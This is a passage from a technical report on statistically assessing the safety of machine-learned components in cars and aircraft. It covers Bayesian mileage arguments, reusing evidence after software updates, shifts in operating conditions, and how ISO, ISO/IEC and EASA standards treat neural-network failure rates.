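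The cause and the remedy were those of a software fault. All the cars had the same software, so Waymo had to change the design and send the change to the whole fleet. (The fault need not have been in a neural network. A car that stops for a bus and then drives on may have recognised the bus and made a bad decision about it.)

The Austin district reported further violations after Waymo installed the first update in November, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. A fix therefore needs its own evidence. Under the provisional proven-in-use rule, a manufacturer may set an incident aside if it has eliminated the cause, but Waymo could have shown that the update did this only by counting encounters with stopped buses again. To support a claim that the new software passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo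 would need about 3,000 new encounters without a violation.

### Adding prior confidence to the miles

Starting from zero seems wasteful if the developers have good reasons to trust the new software. Bayesian statistics allows an assessor to combine those reasons with test results. Before the test, the assessor assigns probabilities to different failure rates. These probabilities, called the prior, are then updated according to how well each rate predicts the results. However, an assessor may be able to defend one or two statements about the failure rate but not a complete probability distribution, and filling in the rest with a convenient formula can make the answer too optimistic.

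In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2020) apply the method to automated cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Suppose that an assessor wants to be 95% sure that a car's death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before any road testing, the evidence from development makes the assessor 90% sure that the rate is at most a tenth of that. The calculation has three steps:

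1. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly a tenth of the average, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the average, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one.
2. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is good are (0.9 / 0.1) × e^(0.9np), where p is the average death rate. The exponent contains 0.9 because the two possible rates differ by 0.9p.
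3. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds start at 9 to 1, so n must be ln(19/9) / 0.9p, or about 76 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that road data alone would require about 275 million miles without a death. An assessor with the same prior confidence in the aircraft sign detector, 90% sure that it overlooks at most 1 sign in 50,000, would need about 4,200 clean encounters instead of 15,000. The size of this reduction depends heavily on the prior.

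| Prior confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the average | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

The last two rows are higher than 275 million because the usual test does not account for prior doubts. An assessor who strongly suspected that the car was bad should still have doubts after it passes.

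The first row shows that an assessor who is confident enough beforehand needs no road evidence. This is the method's main weakness, because the argument can only be as good as the reasons for the prior. A developer's history could be one such reason. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, ten earlier products that all met their targets would justify about 92% confidence, but only if those products were similar to the new one and somebody had measured their failure rates. Raising prior confidence from 80% to 90% halves the required mileage, and it would be hard to show that an assessor's judgement is accurate to within ten percentage points.

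A single death makes the prior much less valuable. If one occurs, an assessor who was 90% sure needs at least 311 million miles with no others, because a death is ten times more likely in a given distance at the average rate than at a tenth of it. (Even more miles are necessary if the assessor thought that the true rate might be lower still.)

In this approach, the disciplined software process complements measurement. Requirements reviews, data checks and proofs do not provide a failure rate, but they can justify some confidence in one, which road data then test. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues find that prior knowledge helps a lot when the design supports strong expectations of safety before road testing, though some targets remain out of practical reach. They also warn that extrapolating the falling rate at which human safety drivers have to take over from test cars does not support a safety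 claim.

### Replacing a network with one thought to be better

Schildbach points out that, strictly speaking, a system must not change during a statistical test. Robotaxi companies update their software much too often to meet this condition. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026 and drove another 50.7 million in the following three months. At that pace, one version would have to stay in service for 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

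Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too little data for each. For example, its totals suggest that no further serious-injury crashes occurred between April and June, when human drivers would have had roughly ten, although the totals leave out cases without an available police report. Data from those three months alone show with 95% confidence only that the rate was at least about 70% lower than for human drivers, compared with 85% for the whole record, and they show almost nothing about rarer outcomes.

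Waymo compares this pooling to research on automatic emergency braking, which often combines systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure a technology's effect on road safety, but it doesn't show that the latest version is safe. Waymo accepts this distinction and approves each release through a separate process before it goes on the road. The pooled record is better evidence about that process, which has so far produced versions that together had few serious crashes, so the record could support a prior for the next version.

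Developers can't simply apply the old version's reliability record to the new one, even if everybody agrees that the new version is better. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* that assessors who use their beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic after testing, even when the new system is certain to be more reliable.

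In an invented example, an assessor thinks an old detector misses either 1 pedestrian in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, with equal probability. The developers release an update that would halve the higher miss rate to 1 in 2,000 but leave the lower one unchanged. The updated detector then encounters 3,000 pedestrians and misses none. The target is 1 miss in 10,000, so the assessor needs to know whether the detector has the lower miss rate.

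| Prior for the updated detector | Chance that a bad detector passes the test | Confidence afterwards that the detector is good |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the old detector | 5% | 95% |
| Adjusted for the improvement | 22% | 81% |

The update improved a bad detector but also made it harder to identify through testing, so a test with no failures is weaker evidence than it would have been for the old version. An assessor who reused the old prior, thinking it cautious, would overstate confidence by 14 percentage points.

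A safer way to reuse old evidence is to add the doubt about the old network to the doubt about the update. If there is a 5% chance that the old network exceeds its limit and a 10% chance that the new one is worse than the old, the chance that the new one exceeds the limit is at most 15%. The 10% estimate still needs evidence, and a better average is not enough, because a network can improve on most pedestrians and get worse on wheelchair users.

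Developers can get direct evidence about an update by replaying stored sensor data through the old and new networks. The new network can only fail where the old one failed or where the two disagree. If the old one fails in fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters, and the two give different answers in 1 in 20,000, the new one fails in fewer than 1 in 4,000. Nobody has to label the recordings to count disagreements, so developers can use a huge number of them. This works well for small updates, but if the networks disagree in 1% of encounters, people will have to examine those cases to see which network was right. Replay is also less useful for software that steers the car, because a different decision would have changed what the cameras saw next.

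### Changes in driving conditions

A frozen network's failure region stays the same, but the traffic around it changes, partly because of the operator's own decisions. Phoenix accounted for 37% of Waymo's driverless miles up to March 2026 but 23% of those in the next three months, as Waymo's mileage grew faster in other cities. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile on the streets Waymo uses in San Francisco as on those it uses in Phoenix. As with Fleets A and B, engineers can correct for the changing mix of cities because they know each city's mileage and crash rate.

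Engineers can't make the same correction for things that did not exist when they collected the data. Suppose a detector has passed 15,000 encounters, enough to show a miss rate below 1 in 5,000, and a new kind of electric scooter then appears in 1 encounter in 1,000. With no evidence about how the detector handles these scooters, a cautious engineer would assume that it misses all of them, as Kläs and colleagues do for inputs outside the intended scope. The upper bound on the miss rate then rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 6 in 5,000, and the scooters account for most of those possible misses.

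A few hundred encounters with the scooters would reduce this uncertainty, since 300 without a miss would bring the total back to about 1.05 in 5,000. Watching for new kinds of road user and testing the detector on them therefore takes much less work than repeating the whole test. This works only if somebody notices the change, and people may not notice a subtle one, such as a gradual shift in clothing or headlamp colour, until the failures begin.

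Another precaution is to discard old data after a fixed time, but this limits what a fleet's record can show. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, one year would provide about 200 million miles. Even if nobody died, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the American average. A bigger fleet could establish a lower limit within the same year, but it would also put more cars with the same faults on the road.

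## What current standards ask of learned components

A manufacturer needs to know whether an assessor will accept a measured failure rate before relying on one. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body for engineers, warns that developers build AI components differently from both software and hardware. They therefore cannot show safety in the conventional way and need other arguments. Several standards bodies have since published or drafted documents on what those arguments should contain.

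| Document | Field | Latest status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published December 2024 | A process, with numbers that each project sets for itself |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Published January 2024 | Nothing mandatory |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | In draft, April 2026 | A process |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation | Published March 2024 | A process, and failure probabilities where the safety assessment is numerical |
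| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation | In draft, due by the end of 2026 | A process |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Neural networks in general | In draft, December 2025 | Limits that developers choose before testing |

### Three kinds of error in a car

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. According to its scope, ISO wants manufacturers to deal with output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. All three could make a car drive past a stop sign:

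| Type of error | Why the car missed the sign | Which cars have the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The network has not learned to recognise stop signs half covered by a branch | All of them |
| Systematic error | A programming mistake cuts off the edge of the image that contained the sign | All of them |
| Random hardware error | A fault in a memory chip changed some of the network's weights | Only this one |

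The first two errors both recur in every car. A programmer can remove the cropping mistake completely, but better training data will only make missed signs rarer. ISO therefore applies ISO 26262 to the cropping mistake and the faulty chip, and builds on ISO 21448 for the network's limits.

ISO considers it impossible to specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptable, because AI has so many uses and is changing so quickly. Each project instead has to produce an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why its evidence shows that the AI is safe enough. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom than under ISO 26262, but assessors have no standard figure to compare the results with.

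### The stop-sign example

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the specification for a network that detects stop signs. The example covers only output insufficiencies and leaves the other errors to ISO 26262.

The starting point is a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs they expect the car to meet, which gives a limit for each sign. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the car's braking distance and the number of detections needed before the car reacts. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

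- The network must detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must avoid reporting a stop sign in at least 99% of the frames in which there is none.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the rest of the system. If engineers count frames from all signs together, a network could meet the first requirement while never detecting 5% of stop signs, provided it detected the other 95% in every frame. At ten frames a second, a network exactly at the limit of the second requirement would report a nonexistent sign six times a minute, so the car can't brake for every detection.

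Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and says developers must justify this choice. That would be difficult, because a detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 while detecting signs in 90% of frames instead of the required 95%. Developers would need to check the original requirements separately.

**The evidence**

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define the inputs the network must handle, trace each data requirement to a safety requirement, and report known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Every test needs a pass criterion, and developers choose test cases partly with methods from ISO 26262, such as dividing inputs into classes and testing boundary values.

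In the example, the network must meet its target across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on every viable combination. The data set contains about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, but one image of each type in each combination would take about 74,000, although some combinations will not occur in practice. The developers fill gaps with artificial fog, rain and glare.

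They also collected the images in Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so they remove signs that British roads don't have and check that the two cameras perform similarly. An assessor can follow each of these steps, which is the main advantage of requiring a process, but the steps don't show how often the finished network will miss a sign in Britain.

People who did not develop the network prepare the final test set. They add extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the error rate on such a set is not the failure rate on the road unless developers weight the results by the operational profile.

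In one test with artificial haze, the chosen network still reaches the target at a haze strength of 0.5. Hawkins wants the network to be at least as good as a competent human driver in fog. To compare the two, developers would have to know what visibility a strength of 0.5 represents and how well people recognise signs at that visibility.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has clauses on collecting field data, re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and reapproving a network. It thus treats retraining as a normal part of a product's life, whereas under the proven-in-use clause of ISO 26262, any change may invalidate the earlier field record as evidence.

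### The general report and its successor

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers all industries. It discusses AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.

The report classifies each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes the AI's task, and the technology class depends on how complex the problem is and how far existing standards can cover it. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. A learned rule might qualify if it has few enough parameters for engineers to read and check them all, but a pedestrian detector with millions of weights would not.

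TR 5469 is a technical report, so nothing in it is mandatory. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts may still treat it as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

Ladkin mainly criticizes how TR 5469 divides an AI system into a "model", which holds the system's knowledge, and an "algorithm", which uses the model to produce an answer. TR 5469 compares the algorithm to a software library and suggests that existing standards can often cover it. For a pedestrian detector, the model is the trained network and the algorithm is the inference code that runs it, so the software approach divides the work the same way.

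The division does not suit adaptive control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control after some control surfaces became unavailable. In such a design, the network is part of the controller, which directly commands the moving parts. Ladkin argues that nobody can treat that controller as a library with little role in safety, because a wrong command could cause a crash. He adds that TR 5469 defines neither "model" nor "algorithm", although its account of AI depends on both.

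Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469 is sound for adaptive controllers but weak for a frozen image network, whose weights and code are separate. One of his arguments is that a controller issues commands, whereas the algorithm in TR 5469 makes predictions, though he acknowledges that the report gives predictions only as an example. Failure rates are also harder to apply to adaptive controllers, because a network that keeps learning in flight has no fixed failure region, and a rate measured before take-off may be wrong by landing.

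Ladkin recommends that engineers identify which queries the rest of the system sends to the model and check whether the model's outputs are accurate. He does not say how to turn that accuracy into a statement of risk, which he calls "the big question".

The successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. BSI describes its scope as unchanged. The German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, lists requirements on processes, methods and architectures, to be used with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026.

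### Failure probabilities in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest towards treating a network's errors the way engineers treat hardware failures. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that acts under human oversight.

It asks for a process called learning assurance, which adds steps for managing data, training the network and checking the result to the usual development process. But if the safety assessment of a system is numerical, EASA also expects the network's performance figures to provide a cautious estimate of how likely each type of failure is. Its suggested method has nine steps, which for a sign detector come down to the following:

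1. Engineers list the ways in which the component can fail, such as overlooking a sign.
2. They choose a measure of error that reflects the hazard and convert it into a probability for each failure.
3. They estimate how much worse the network may perform on new inputs and add a margin.
4. They calculate how later processing, such as a rule that requires several detections, changes the probability.
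5. They look for conditions in which errors are concentrated, then restrict the system's use or change its design.
6. They write the resulting limits into the safety requirements.

If the margin in the third step is too large to be practical, engineers can constrain the training more tightly or change the system around the network. The fifth step is necessary because, as EASA notes, the estimated error is an average, which can hide a much higher error rate at night. EASA also tells applicants to check that the errors of any redundant components are uncorrelated.

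EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation. For now, the agency will not accept learned components that contain items at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B. Its reasons are that nobody has much experience with the guidance yet and that there is still no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

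### Whether EASA contradicts its position on software

DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software, and the concept paper keeps the traditional assessment for parts that do not use machine learning. So a single learned component can contain both a network with a failure probability and inference code without one.

This is probably because a network still makes errors even when its development process is faultless, so the safety assessment has to account for them. Its developers can also estimate how common those errors are, whereas DO-178C's drafters did not trust any method of doing so for conventional software.

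Pai (2023) wrote in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, that EASA's draft seemed to contradict the agency's view that software has no failure rate. A joint committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning was already arguing about this. Pai reported that opinion there was split in the same way as over conventional software, and asked the list's members for their arguments.

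The System Safety mailing list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (2023) lists no replies under that subject line in the remaining two weeks of the month. Ladkin and Daniels, who had taken opposite sides over failure rates for software, both wrote to the list that August about other subjects.

Pai's later formula for the probability of failure applies equally well to a hand-written program and a neural network, so it doesn't justify allowing a failure rate for one but not the other.

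In practice, engineers can test a limit of 1 overlooked sign in 5,000, but not one of 1 failure in a billion hours. On that view, a component's treatment should depend on how low its limit is, not on whether it learned its behaviour, so an interlock program with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands should be treated the same way as the network. EASA's exclusion of the two highest levels fits this reasoning, since claimed rates would be hardest to test at those levels, though EASA does not give that reason.

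### Aviation rules still in preparation

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. Its plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, links it to the requirements in Chapter III of the EU's AI Act. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. A third issue of the concept paper is due by 2027 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

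The joint committee that Pai mentioned brings together SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards. SAE calls the committee's document ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Pai described it as process guidance meant to give manufacturers a way to comply with regulations. The first version covers only supervised networks that finish training before use, so it excludes controllers that learn in flight.

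The committee has worked since 2019, and its schedule has slipped. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. In the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An aircraft manufacturer that wants to certify a learned component must therefore still agree with the regulator on much of the evidence case by case.

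### A draft on statistical robustness tests

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, circulated for comment in December 2025, covers neural networks in any product. Besides the simulation of rare failures, it describes simpler tests. Developers can measure how far performance falls when they add noise to the inputs, or count how often a specified change, such as different lighting, alters the answer. They must set the limit for each test beforehand, and the draft prescribes no values. It also describes some measures that are suitable only for comparing networks, not for deciding whether one is robust enough.

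Developers should retest a network after converting it for a different chip. Once it is in service, they must regularly collect data that represent its current use and apply the original limits to them. If it continues to learn, they must test each update on both the old and the new mix of inputs.

The draft treats a change in that mix as a robustness problem in itself. Its example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of the speakers are men, its measured performance may change even though it was built for both men's and women's voices. Regular sampling would reveal such a change, which resembles the difference between Fleets A and B.

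The rule for choosing limits is weaker. Developers who have not set a limit at the start of a project may set one during design, taking into account the network's performance in a baseline evaluation. That may be acceptable for a speech recogniser, but for a pedestrian detector it would allow the network's existing performance to determine what counts as good enough. A fault tree instead derives the limit from the harm a failure could cause.
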